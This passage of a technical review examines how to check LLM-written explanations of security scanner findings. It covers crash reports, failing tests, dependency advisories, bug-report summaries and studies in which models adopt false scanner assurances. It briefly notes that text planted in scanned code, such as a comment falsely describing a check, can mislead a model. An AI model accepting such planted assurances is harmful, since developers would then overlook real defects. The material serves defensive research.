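Precision therefore depends on the error rate even if r and w stay fixed. The invented figures below cover 1,000 claims from each of three inputs, and the check wrongly rejects 10% of the sound claims from each.

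| | Few errors | Many errors | Many errors, harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| False claims caught | 40 (80%) | 320 (80%) | 160 (40%) |
| Sound claims wrongly rejected | 95 | 60 | 60 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| False claims among those accepted | 1.2% | 12.9% | 30.8% |

The check works equally well in the first two columns. Its precision rises from 0.30 to 0.84 only because the second input produces more false claims to catch and fewer sound claims that the check could wrongly reject. In the third column, the check misses most of the false claims, but its F1 is higher than in the first. A developer who reads only the accepted claims would be much better off with the first input.

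Giving a model more evidence can change both how often it makes errors and how likely a check is to catch them. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), language models wrote rules for network intrusion detection systems, which search traffic for signs of an attack. When prompts contained only entries from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list of known vulnerabilities, the models rarely invented details. Adding proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack, sharply increased the share of rules with nonexistent network addresses or unrelated CVE numbers. One suggested reason is that this code contains example addresses, which the models may copy into the rule. A membership check would accept a copied address because it appears in the input.

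### What a check can compare

| Input | Claims a program can look up or run | Claims that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Static finding at one location | Rule, weakness type, severity, file, line | Cause, consequences, repair |
| Data-flow trace across files | The same, plus source, sink and order of steps | What happens between the steps |
| Stack trace or crash report | Error type, crash location, order of calls | Why the program reached that state |
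| Failing test | Expected and actual result, whether a repair passes | Which code caused the failure, and how |
| Dependency advisory | CVE number, package, affected and installed versions | Whether an attacker could exploit it in this program |
| Free-text bug report | Quoted error messages, version numbers | Most of the rest, including what is missing |

No published study appears to have run the same check on explanations of all these inputs. The evidence comes from separate experiments that used different models and defined errors differently.

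### Static findings, web scans and smart contracts

A less detailed record can make an explanation look better, as Gupta found with VerityGate. If the web shop's scanner had reported only the rule and line 47, the list of required facts would shrink to the weakness type and the sink location, and the explanation's coverage would rise from 3/6 to 2/2. The wrong source line would also be harder to catch, because without the trace an exact check could show only that the claim about line 34 is unsupported, not that it is wrong.

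A long trace has the opposite effect, because each step is another fact that the model can omit or misplace. No study appears to have measured how the number of errors changes with trace length, and the six findings in the SAFE evaluation are too few to show it.

Web scanners test a running site, so their findings usually identify an address or a port instead of a source line. *Structured Extraction of Vulnerabilities in OpenVAS and Tenable WAS Reports Using LLMs* (2025) compares the reports of two such scanners. An OpenVAS report has separate fields for a vulnerability's impact, how the vulnerability works and how the scanner detected it. With these fields, an exact or entailment check could test claims about consequences that a terse SARIF message would not support.

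The same flaw can look different in each scanner's output. OptionsBleed, for example, makes the Apache web server disclose parts of its memory. Its name in OpenVAS mentions the memory leak, while its name in Tenable gives the affected versions, those before 2.4.28. One scanner classifies it as a web server vulnerability and the other as a component vulnerability. A check written for one format could therefore reject a sound explanation based on the other. The study covers only extracting fields from reports, and there appears to be no comparable test of explanations written from them.

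Several studies have examined explanations for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, but none compared the explanations to a scanner's record. In *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-5 had to decide whether a contract always satisfies a stated property. The researchers read 121 of GPT-4's answers and 304 of GPT-5's, and graded them for coherence, completeness and correctness. The models rarely misunderstood the property. If a model answered that the property fails, it also had to give a counterexample, which counted as complete if it contained every step needed to break the property. Such a counterexample is easier to check than ordinary prose because someone can run the steps.

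*Smart-LLaMA-DPO* (2025) had five security experts rate explanations for correctness, thoroughness and clarity. Each expert rated a different type of vulnerability, so a difference in scores between two types could simply mean that one expert was stricter.

*Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) tested the effect of adding findings from Slither, a static scanner for smart contracts, to the models' input. The findings helped the models detect vulnerabilities more accurately, but the models often adopted Slither's verdict with little scrutiny unless the prompt told them to challenge each finding. Scanner findings can therefore improve a model's average accuracy while making it repeat the scanner's mistakes.

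### Crash reports

A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when a program failed, usually with file names and line numbers. An exact check can confirm where the program crashed, but the cause may lie elsewhere.

*Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to add a location, a root cause and a suggested repair to 492 crash reports from eight Java projects. In one version, the model received only the methods (Java's name for functions) in the stack trace. In the other, it worked as an agent that could follow calls to further methods.

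| What the enhanced report contained | Stack-trace methods only | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Method where the program crashed (100 reports, graded by hand) | 100% | 100% |
| Complete root cause (same 100 reports) | 46% | 58% |
| The developers' own repair (same 100 reports) | 29% | 41% |
| A method the developers changed to fix the bug (all 492 reports) | 40% | 43% |

A root cause counted as complete only if it explained what led to the symptom. For example, a report that said the program crashed because it used an object that did not exist also had to explain why the object was missing. A check of crash locations would have passed all 200 hand-graded reports, although roughly half of them lacked a complete cause.

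An LLM judge then graded the reports for all 492 crashes. Its agreement with the human labels on the hand-graded sample was substantial (kappa 0.77). But it found a complete cause in 34% of the simpler version's reports and 35% of the agent's, so the agent's 12-point advantage almost disappeared. The two sets of crashes differ, which may explain part of the change. A single kappa can also be high despite weak agreement on root causes if the judge does well on easy questions such as the crash location.

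In an operating system's kernel, the core that manages memory, files and devices, the cause can be even further from the crash. Many kernel crashes come from fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until it fails. In *KernelDiag*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 279 Linux kernel crashes. The evidence for each was a crash report, the system calls that triggered the crash and the kernel's log messages. In 115 cases (41%), the faulty function appeared nowhere in this evidence.

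In one example, the kernel crashed in `ext4_es_cache_extent`, but the fault was in `__ext4_fill_super`, which had accepted a corrupted file system when the kernel first loaded it. Neither that function nor its file appears in the crash report. A membership check against the report would therefore reject the correct function and accept any of the wrong ones in the list of calls.

The KernelDiag system uses DeepSeek-V3 agents to find the faulty function and explain the crash. Its first choice was correct in 53% of the cases where the evidence named the faulty function, but in only 5% (6 of 115) where it did not. The system was therefore wrong more often in the cases where an exact check could not confirm a correct answer.

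Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate the explanations from 1 to 5. The judge had the developers' fix for comparison.

| Explanations | Usefulness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the right function (93) | 3.73 | 4.28 |
| Based on the wrong function (186) | 2.54 | 4.18 |
| All 279, with complete evidence | 2.94 | 4.22 |
| All 279, without the crash report | 1.19 | 3.97 |

The explanations were about equally clear whether the function was right or wrong. They remained fairly clear even without the crash report, when the usefulness score fell almost to the minimum. A judge that scores clarity would therefore miss most of the damage caused by poor evidence.

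Naming the right function does not guarantee a complete explanation either. For the file-system crash, KernelDiag correctly traced the fault to `__ext4_fill_super`, but its printed explanation omits the flag that let the corrupted file system bypass the kernel's checks. The developers' description of the fix focuses on that flag.

Other kinds of crash are also harder to diagnose with less evidence. In *Holmes* (2026), which covers mobile apps written in several programming languages, diagnoses got worse without logs, information about parallel threads or code beyond the stack trace. *ChatDBG* (2024) found that bugs in Python programs were generally harder to diagnose the further the cause was from the visible failure. When asked questions written for the specific error, the tool gave an accurate explanation and a usable fix in 67% of trials, and another round of dialogue raised this to 85%.

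### Failing tests

A failing test shows what the developer expected and what the program produced instead, and a tool can rerun it after a repair. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) used such tests in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* to examine which evidence leads to good explanations.

They took 12 small defects from real Java projects and translated them into Python. For each one, they prepared eight pieces of evidence: the code, the error message, the failing test, the docstring (a description that programmers write inside a function) and four slices. A slice contains the lines of code most closely connected to the failure. The experiment covered every single piece, every pair, every group of three and the full set of eight, which makes 93 combinations. Three models, gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, explained each defect three times from every combination. An explanation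 earned one point for each of six criteria:

- Readability: a standard formula puts the text at a school grade level of 12 or below.
- Problem identification: it identifies the correct problem.
- Causal clarity: it connects the fault to the failure.
- Actionability: it gives concrete next steps.
- Grounding: it contains at least two references to the code, such as line numbers or function names.
- Brevity: it is short enough.

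A program calculated readability and grounding, and an LLM judge decided the other four checks. In each experiment, the same model wrote the explanations, judged them and generated the repairs, so the judgements could favour the model's own style.

The code and the failing test helped most. For DeepSeek-V3.2, pairs of evidence that included the code scored 1.18 points higher than pairs that did not, and pairs with the test scored 0.97 points higher. In groups of three, the gains were 0.99 points for the code and 0.80 for the test. Grok-4.1-fast also benefited from both, while gpt-5-mini benefited mainly from slices.

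Docstrings lowered DeepSeek's score by 0.44 to 0.61 points. Porbeck and colleagues suggest that docstrings add noise. But when a prompt contains only two or three pieces of evidence, a docstring also replaces another piece, so some of the drop may come from the missing code or test. The comparison does not show that adding a docstring to an otherwise complete prompt lowers the score.

To validate the judges, 12 people with a software background labelled 24 explanations written by gpt-5-mini. The table shows how often the three judges agreed with their labels on average, and how often a judge that passed every explanation would have agreed.

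| Criterion | LLM judges | Passing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 86% | 91% |
| Causal clarity | 74% | 78% |
| Actionability | 88% | 90% |
| Brevity | 58% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues consider the judges reliable for the first three criteria, but the human labels were so positive that agreement alone cannot support this conclusion. A sample with more bad explanations would be a better test.

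The scores for gpt-5-mini are also hard to reconcile. In the main experiment, its explanations from the full evidence averaged 1.36 points out of 6. In the validation study, gpt-5-mini judged its own full-evidence explanations, and its pass rates imply an average of about 3.5 points on four criteria alone. The validation covered eight of the 12 defects, but even if explanations for the other four defects had scored zero, the overall average would be above 2. The judging conditions may have differed between the two experiments.

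Porbeck and colleagues then asked the models to repair the defects, with and without an explanation in the prompt. They sorted the explanations by total score and compared the lowest-scoring quarter with the highest-scoring quarter. These are the shares of repairs that passed the test in the experiments with groups of three.

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
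|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 34% | 89% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 42% | 38% | 71% |
| gpt-5-mini | 31% | 35% | 58% |

For DeepSeek and Grok, low-scoring explanations were associated with fewer successful repairs than no explanation. The explanations may not have caused this difference, because an easy defect is more likely to receive both a good explanation and a working repair, and each quarter can contain a different mix of the 12 defects. The results without an explanation are also imprecise because they come from only 36 attempts per model. A successful repair had to pass only the test that exposed the defect, so it could have broken something else. Higher-scoring explanations did not clearly lead to repairs closer to the smallest correct one.

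The grounding score is the criterion most like the exact checks discussed earlier, but it predicted repair success only weakly, and less well than problem identification, causal clarity and actionability did. The web shop explanation would earn the grounding point just for mentioning its wrong source line and its invented function. When slices were the only evidence, they raised explanation scores mainly by raising the grounding score. A tool that chose evidence to maximise code references could therefore favour slices without making its explanations more helpful.

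The study also shows why results from different programming languages are difficult to compare. Without explanations, the models repaired 72–78% of the original Java defects but only 31–50% of the Python translations. Porbeck and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had seen some of the well-known Java defects in training. They inspected the Java repairs by hand and tested the Python ones automatically, so the grading may also account for some of the gap. Either way, the gap is weak evidence of which language is harder to explain. Bae and colleagues compared metrics on code summaries and found that claim-scoring methods performed about equally well on Python and Java.

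### Dependency advisories

A dependency scanner compares a program's libraries with a database of known vulnerabilities. A CVE number, package name and version are easy to look up, but without the database a false advisory can look as convincing as a real one.

Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE numbers and 100 invented ones, with no other information, and asked it to write the advisories. An evaluator found 96 of the advisories for real numbers believable, and 97 of those for invented numbers. For the real numbers, the evaluator found that 95 of the 100 descriptions were totally different from the official text. ChatGPT did not recognise any of the invented numbers as fake. A lookup in the US National Vulnerability Database would have caught all of them, since the researchers had used it to confirm that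 the numbers did not exist. To catch the false descriptions of real vulnerabilities, a tool would also have to retrieve the official text and compare its meaning with the description's.

Models make fewer errors when they have that text, but the rate depends on the field. In *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions* (2025), five models merged descriptions of the same vulnerability from several databases. The researchers checked 100 vulnerabilities and marked a field as hallucinated if it contained any fabricated information. With a basic prompt, the average rates across the five models were:

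| Field | Fabricated |
|---|---|
| Type of attacker | 13% |
| Type of vulnerability | 15% |
| Attack vector (how an attack reaches the program) | 17% |
| Impact | 19% |
| Root cause | 21% |

The models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old, and the researchers' own method reduced the error rates considerably. Still, the rates were highest for root causes and impacts, which is a problem for exact checks. These fields are free text, so a program can't compare them with a fixed list as it can the type of vulnerability.

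The rates also exclude omissions. One vulnerability in KVM, a Linux component for running virtual machines, affects only certain processor models and modes. GPT-4 left out this restriction and described a general failure to handle an instruction. The sources support every word of that description, but it could lead someone to overestimate the number of affected machines.

An advisory cannot show whether a vulnerability matters in a particular program. According to *VEX-Bench* (2026), matching names and versions produces many false alerts. Scanners can remove some of them by checking whether the program calls the vulnerable function, but an attack may still depend on the program's configuration. *SCARVA* (2026) describes a system for auditing agents that investigate such questions. The system records every tool call, file access and web request, and scores the agent on measures such as whether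 the vulnerable code is reachable, whether a working exploit exists and how good the evidence is. A working exploit is the easiest of these to verify, because a tool can run it.

### Bug reports and inserted errors

An exact check has the least to compare when the input is a free-text bug report, and technical details in the text can confuse the model. In *ChatGPT Inaccuracy Mitigation during Technical Report Understanding* (2024), a version of ChatGPT that could search the bug reports of two projects correctly answered 36.4% of 412 questions about them. One of the main difficulties was understanding stack traces. The researchers improved the answers with a system whose steps included parsing the traces into their parts.

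*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* examines both natural errors and errors inserted on purpose. For the natural errors, Nirujan and colleagues had Llama 3.2 write 80 summaries with sections for the steps to reproduce, the actual behaviour and the expected behaviour. They instructed the model to write "Not specified" if a section was missing. Three annotators then labelled each part as supported, incomplete or fabricated, with a kappa of 0.85.

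Incomplete parts were almost four times as common as fabricated ones. The researchers limited the summaries to 90 or 180 tokens (words or parts of words), which probably caused some of the omissions. A tool with a higher limit might produce a different mix of errors.

Nirujan and colleagues needed many more examples to train a detector, so they had a language model insert errors into 3,800 structured summaries. It added content to 1,684, removed content from 1,683 and changed the order of the steps in 433. They left about another 3,800 unchanged. They then trained four small models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, to predict whether a summary contained an error, which section it was in and what type it was. Ministral-3B did best, with an F1 of 0.89 for whole summaries, averaged over those with and without errors.

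| Ministral-3B's results | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of error** | | | |
| Added content | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.976 |
| Changed order | 0.963 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| Removed content | 0.831 | 0.383 | 0.525 |
| **By section** | | | |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.935 | 0.851 | 0.891 |
| Actual behaviour | 0.989 | 0.656 | 0.789 |
| Expected behaviour | 1.000 | 0.675 | 0.806 |

The detector identified almost all the additions but little more than a third of the removals, which leave no text in the summary for it to compare with the report. The researchers analysed 163 wrong predictions and most often attributed them to missing or implicit information (73 cases). The exact count is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about these explanations at first (kappa = 0.20).

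Recall differed between sections partly because they contained different types of error. Removals made up half of the errors in the two behaviour sections and 36% of those in the steps, and all the changes of order were in the steps. If recall depended only on the type of error, it would be about 0.67 for the behaviour sections and 0.73 for the steps. Recall was very close to this estimate in both behaviour sections but was 0.85 in the steps, so errors in the steps seem easier to locate for other reasons too. Nirujan and colleagues suggest that the clearer structure of the steps helps.

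The mix of errors also affects how well the detector would work in practice. The recall values in the table average 0.69 when weighted by the benchmark's mix, but 0.50 when weighted by the natural mix of 47.9% incomplete and 12.3% fabricated parts, even if recall for each type stays the same. This is a rough estimate, because the detector may flag a summary correctly but assign the wrong type of error.

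Natural errors may also be harder to recognise than inserted ones of the same type, since the verifiers that Mermigkis and colleagues tested did worse on natural errors. A detector trained on inserted errors can learn patterns in the output of the model that inserted them, such as how it phrases an added sentence, that natural errors may lack. The high score for additions may therefore also overstate how well the detector recognises natural ones.

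The study's use of small models is another reason for caution. Without the special training, the three larger of these models reached an F1 of only 0.31 to 0.68 on whole summaries, depending on the model and prompt. Training clearly helped on this benchmark, but the study did not compare the detector with a large current model as judge. It also did not test the detector on the 80 summaries with natural errors, and Nirujan and colleagues leave tests on real, manually labelled errors to future work.

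## What happens when the explanation matches the evidence and the evidence is wrong?

The checks described so far use the scanner's evidence as their standard. In the web shop, that evidence is misleading. Line 33 of `OrderController.java` rejects every `id` that contains a non-digit character, so the attack cannot work, but the scanner did not recognise the line as a safeguard. An explanation can follow the record exactly:

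> The application has an SQL injection vulnerability. It reads `request.getParameter("id")` at `OrderController.java:31`, passes the value to `findOrder(id)`, joins it to the text of a query at `OrderDao.java:45` and runs the query at `OrderDao.java:47`.

Or it can describe what the program really does:

> This finding is a false positive. `OrderController.java:33` rejects any `id` that contains a non-digit character, so no attack string can get through.

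| Comparison with the record | Faithful explanation | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Names and line numbers | All present | Line 33 is missing |
| Claim precision | 100% | 0% |
| Coverage of the six required facts | 6/6 | 0/6 |
| Verdict of a perfect LLM judge | Supported | Unsupported |

The faithful but misleading explanation gets a perfect score, while the true one fails every test. Even comparing the misleading explanation with the source files might not help, because only its first sentence is false, and the program does read, pass, join and send the value exactly as the rest describes.

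False findings from scanners are common. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) counted 328 false positives among 433 scanner findings at Tencent, and each finding took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect. The share of false positives depends on the scanner and the code. In one benchmark in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, 39–52% of the working programs that scanners flagged were secure.

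A scanner can miss a safeguard because it loses track of a value between functions. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* used the coding agent Codex to sort 5,896 false positives by cause. Lost context between functions was a major cause for both traditional scanners and tools based on language models.

In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, a survey of invented and unsupported security reports, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn that language-model agents working from scanner output can turn doubtful alerts into fluent reports that look rigorous. Such a report can mislead readers even if it contains no invented details.

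The survey proposes a Deductive Coverage Score to expose the gap:

DCS = conditions for which the text gives concrete evidence / all conditions that must hold

For the web shop, the conditions might be that outside input enters the program, that it reaches the query without an effective check, and that an attack works under realistic circumstances. The faithful explanation gives evidence only for the first, so it scores 1/3. But false evidence also counts, so adding the false statement "lines 32 and 33 contain no check" would raise the score to 2/3. Ding and colleagues did not test the score.

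### Do models notice false evidence?

If the prompt includes the code, the model could detect the scanner's error. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat true and false evidence about the same code.

In a preliminary study, the researchers tested whether models misread code. The model deepseek-chat predicted the output of 135 small Python programs, reasoning step by step. The researchers extracted 1,257 claims from its reasoning and checked them against the programs and records of their execution. None of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. Errors occurred only in claims about values specific to one run, such as the length of a text or the number of times a loop repeats. Of these claims, 3.0% were wrong on one benchmark and 0.4% on the other.

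This result seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that misread code was one of the most common errors in explanations of vulnerabilities. The Python programs were an easier test, since the model predicted nearly all their outputs correctly.

In a second preliminary test, the model judged 30 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and its patched version. It got both versions right for 10 pairs without a scanner's notes and 11 with them. In several cases it had reached the right judgement by itself, then changed it to agree with a note.

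For the main study, Liu and Gao wrote their own static analyser. For each risky operation, such as writing to an array, the analyser's notes list the checks that protect it (assurances) and any missing protection (alarms). They then varied the notes while keeping the code and the task the same.

| Notes in the prompt | Functions in the main set |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All notes, all true | 374 |
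| True notes about operations near the patch | 189 |
| True alarms about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance that a missing check exists | 83 vulnerable |
| False alarm that an existing check is missing | 97 patched |

One false assurance was that line 12 checks whether a number is negative, when line 12 contained only `return -1;`. A model could refute every false note by reading the function. The study covers 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits, each ending in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

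True notes hardly helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by two percentage points, and showing notes about the patched operations raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by six points, but both gains could be due to chance.

False assurances made some models miss more vulnerable functions. With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of them, compared with 64% when it was given false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven models tested later also had significant drops, of 13 to 19 points, with the largest in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

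False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations, and sometimes they raised it. With false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of patched functions, up from 67%. Its answers disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Most of the other models' answers also disputed false alarms more often than false assurances, but qwen-plus's answers disputed assurances slightly more often.

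Accuracy alone can hide this difference, because a false alarm cannot push a model much further towards "vulnerable" if it already flags nearly everything. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

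They defined the measure after seeing results from four configurations, then wrote down their prediction before testing seven new models. On average, false assurances moved the new models towards "safe" by 0.11, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24.

Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm about a missing check prompts the model to look for it, whereas an assurance gives the model a reason not to look. Alternatively, it may be harder to establish that a check is absent than that it is present. To test this, they asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually detect both when asked. It also wrongly refuted 45% of the true alarms, compared with 2% of the true assurances. A tool that relied on this step alone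 to verify scanner findings could dismiss many real ones.

### Verifying the notes first

Changing the wording of the prompt did not reliably help. When the prompt presented assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on the main set. On new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the source line that contradicted a false assurance had no effect.

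A separate verification step worked better. In one call, the model checks every note against the code and quotes the line that determines whether the note is true. A second call then audits the function, given the confirmed notes and a list of those the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% without lowering its accuracy with true notes. For qwen-plus, the gain was six points and not significant. In an earlier comparison, removing the contradicted notes without mentioning them helped less than listing them.

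The study measured verdicts and whether answers disputed the notes, not the quality of explanations. A model can reach a correct verdict through wrong reasoning, so the 12 points do not show that its explanations improved. The study tested only single C and C++ functions, and the false notes were artificial. Real scanners may make mistakes that are harder to refute.

The results still suggest that explanations are most at risk when a model accepts an assurance, because models that did so often restated it as a fact. If a scanner wrongly reports that a value has been checked, an explanation can repeat the error, pass every comparison with the record and lead a developer to ignore a real defect. Text planted in the scanned code, such as a comment that falsely describes a check, can mislead a model in the same way.

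The web shop finding is a false alarm, and the models in this study were good at disputing false alarms. But those models were given the code and asked whether it was vulnerable. The prompt for SAFE, the explainer by Johnson and colleagues, presupposes a vulnerability, and SAFE's explanations of false positives did too. Whether a model questions an alarm may therefore depend on whether the prompt leaves open the possibility that the alarm is false.

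### Rereading the code

The simplest stronger check is to have a model judge the finding from the source code before explaining it. *ZeroFalse* (2025) does this with the data-flow trace and the surrounding code, and reached an F1 of 0.912 on a Java benchmark and 0.955 on real projects. In the web shop, this check could find line 33.

In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tried to make these verdicts more reliable by running the model several times. A consistency check compares the verdicts, and a second method has the model read the reasoning from each run before choosing a verdict. With these methods, three models reached at least 98% recall and 94.8% specificity on each of three test suites. Specificity is the share of false positives that the model correctly dismisses. A real bug counted towards recall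 if the tool marked it for repair or for a person to examine.

One of the suites, Juliet, is public, and the model o4-mini could often identify its test cases even after Klieber and colleagues removed identifying details. They therefore rely mainly on another suite, FormAI, which they scored against their own unpublished judgements.

Agreement between repeated runs is evidence of correctness only to the extent that their errors are independent. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, three runs will all be wrong only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). But if the model overlooks line 33 for the same reason every time, perhaps because the prompt leaves it out, all three runs will agree on the wrong verdict.

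Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, found that many errors remained when models judged the same finding repeatedly. Their test set of 200 scanner findings from Android kernel drivers, the code that connects the operating system to hardware, contained 40 confirmed bugs and 160 false positives. Codex and BugLens, a system built to filter such findings, each judged every finding three times with GPT-5.5. Even by majority verdict, they dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs, depending on the system and prompt.

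These models did much worse than those in Klieber and colleagues' tests, probably in part because driver code depends on distant functions and settings. In one false positive, the dangerous code could run only if one function returned "true". The source contained two versions of that function, and the build settings selected the one that always returned "false". A model that read the code but missed the setting could wrongly conclude that the reported defect was real.

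### Analysing all possible inputs

Confirming a defect takes less evidence than ruling one out. It is enough to find one situation in which the reported error occurs, whereas ruling the defect out requires showing that the error doesn't occur in any situation the program can encounter.

- The finding is real if E(x) holds for at least one x in X.
- The finding is a false positive if E(x) holds for no x in X.

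One failing input can prove that a finding is real, but testing harmless inputs cannot prove it false because another input might still trigger the error. Li and colleagues therefore built Evident, in which a language model prepares the analysis but does not decide the result. The model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the necessary objects and calls the suspicious code. The static analyser Frama-C/Eva then examines the harness using sets of values that cover every possible input, rather than trying inputs one at a time. Evident dismisses a finding only if the analyser rules out the error for all of them.

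Evident handles C code, but an equivalent analysis of the web shop would let `id` be any text, follow it through line 33 and show that only digits can reach the query. If the harness called `findOrder` directly, it would skip line 33 and the false positive would remain. Li and colleagues found that missing checks of this kind contributed to nine of the 58 false positives that Evident failed to dismiss with GPT-5.5.

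A more dangerous harness excludes the inputs that trigger a real bug. In one case, the model let an index take any value but then added a test that stopped the program if the index was too large. The analyser would have found no error, because the test excluded the values that cause one. Evident therefore checks that the harness has not narrowed the inputs and that the analysis reaches the reported operation without bypassing an earlier step of the trace. If a check fails, the model can repair the harness. If the repair fails too, the finding stays open.

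| Method, with GPT-5.5 | False positives dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex reads the code | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens reads the code | 127 | 14 |
| Evident, model chooses the input values, no harness checks | 116 | 9 |
| Evident, all input values, no harness checks | 99 | 1 |
| Evident, model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
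| Evident, complete | 102 | 0 |

The complete system was less accurate overall (71.0%) than the methods that only read code (73.0–76.5%), because it left more false positives for people to inspect. But it was the only one that dismissed no real bugs, and this was also true with three other models. When GPT-5.5 saw the analyser's results but made the final decision itself, it overruled correct warnings about four bugs.

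Zero errors in 40 cases does not rule out errors in other cases, since a method that missed 7% of real bugs would still have about a 5% chance of missing none of the 40. The researchers also developed the harness checks on the same 200 findings, though with a different model. They acknowledge that the checks do not prove a harness preserves every relevant behaviour of the program. When Evident keeps a finding, the analyser could not rule out the error, but the error may not be real.

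### Running the program

The most direct evidence that a defect is real comes from running the program in an isolated environment, with an input meant to trigger the reported defect, and observing whether it occurs. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this step to check whether a known vulnerability recurs in similar software. Its system, InfraScope, first checks the candidate against the code and then tries to reproduce it. If InfraScope cannot run the program safely, it lists the conditions that remain unresolved.

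InfraScope reported 31 candidate vulnerabilities, and human reviewers judged 24 to be real. In most of the seven false positives, the code ran as predicted but was not a vulnerability. One program let users run their own code in a notebook, which was an intended feature. In another case, only a trusted operator could choose the suspicious file. Running a program can show what it does, but whether that behaviour is a security defect depends on who is supposed to be able to cause it.

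The test can also be wrong. According to *AnyPoC* (2026), a model that writes a test may invent the result or rely on unrealistic settings. AnyPoC therefore has a separate checker rerun the test in a fresh environment, without access to the first model's reasoning. Klieber and colleagues added a validity check to tests written by a language model. The check rejected every test aimed at a false positive, so a test that passed the check was strong evidence of a real defect.

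Without such checks, a success message may be weak evidence of a defect. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined published reproductions of vulnerabilities and found that their success signals had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 45%. The signals therefore appeared in 60% of the genuine cases and 55% of the others, so they barely distinguished the two. Some tests had only simulated the defect, and others had reported intended behaviour as the defect.

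### Why a failed reproduction does not clear a finding

If a tester sends an attack string to the web shop and line 33 rejects it, the test shows only that this input fails on this route. Another page might call `findOrder` without checking the value. An attack may also fail because of the test environment. *From Runnable to Verifiable* describes an official solution for a known vulnerability that ran but did not produce the required result on the researchers' system. *Antiproof* (2026) points out that special hardware and logins through an outside service are hard to simulate, so a tool can miss real vulnerabilities.

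How much a failure counts depends on how often the tool succeeds with real defects. Let p be the probability that the finding is real before the test, and s the share of real defects that the tool can reproduce. If the tool never reproduces a defect that does not exist, then

P(real | failed test) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose a reported defect has a 50% chance of being real (p = 0.5), and a test would reproduce a real defect 60% of the time (s = 0.6). If the test fails to reproduce the defect, the probability that it is real falls to 29%. With s = 0.95, it falls to 5%. An explanation that calls a finding a false positive after one failed attempt to reproduce it may therefore be badly overconfident.

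Reading the code first can make a test more informative. *VulnSAGE* (2026) tries to reproduce a finding only if the code supports it, and uses the conditions found in the code to design the test. In the image library libtiff, this analysis identified the kind of file needed to trigger a previously unknown defect. Tools can also search for a suitable input automatically, but Ding and colleagues note that those that try many varied inputs can miss defects that require one specific value, and those that explore every path can run out of time as the number of branches grows.

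Even a successful reproduction confirms only the finding. If line 33 were absent and the attack worked, the test would confirm the SQL injection. The explanation could still name the wrong source line, give a made-up severity score of 9.8 or recommend a repair that leaves the concatenation in place, so it would still need checking against the record and the code.

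## Do explanations built from inspected code and rules help developers?

Johnson and colleagues redesigned SAFE to prevent some errors while it writes an explanation, instead of finding them afterwards and asking the model to fix them. An ordinary program now handles the details that the scanner's record already determines, and the language model must read the project's code before writing the rest.

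### Preventing errors during writing

The redesigned SAFE prepares an explanation in six steps.

1. A program copies the rule, severity, message, location and trace from the SARIF file.
2. It finds the weakness type in a fixed mapping and a stored copy of the CWE catalogue, so the model does not choose one.
3. Fixed rules label each step of the trace as a source, propagator, call, sanitiser or sink. A sanitiser is a step that makes the value safe.
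4. The model looks up the definition of the rule behind the finding, then reads the reported code and both ends of the trace. It can also search the project and open other files.
5. The model fills in a form with set sections: a title, a one-sentence summary, what the vulnerability is, why it matters in this application, where it is and how to fix it. It also writes a note on each step of the trace.
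6. The program checks that every required section is present. It displays the text with the scanner's own message one click away.

Each measure addresses a different error in the web shop explanation.

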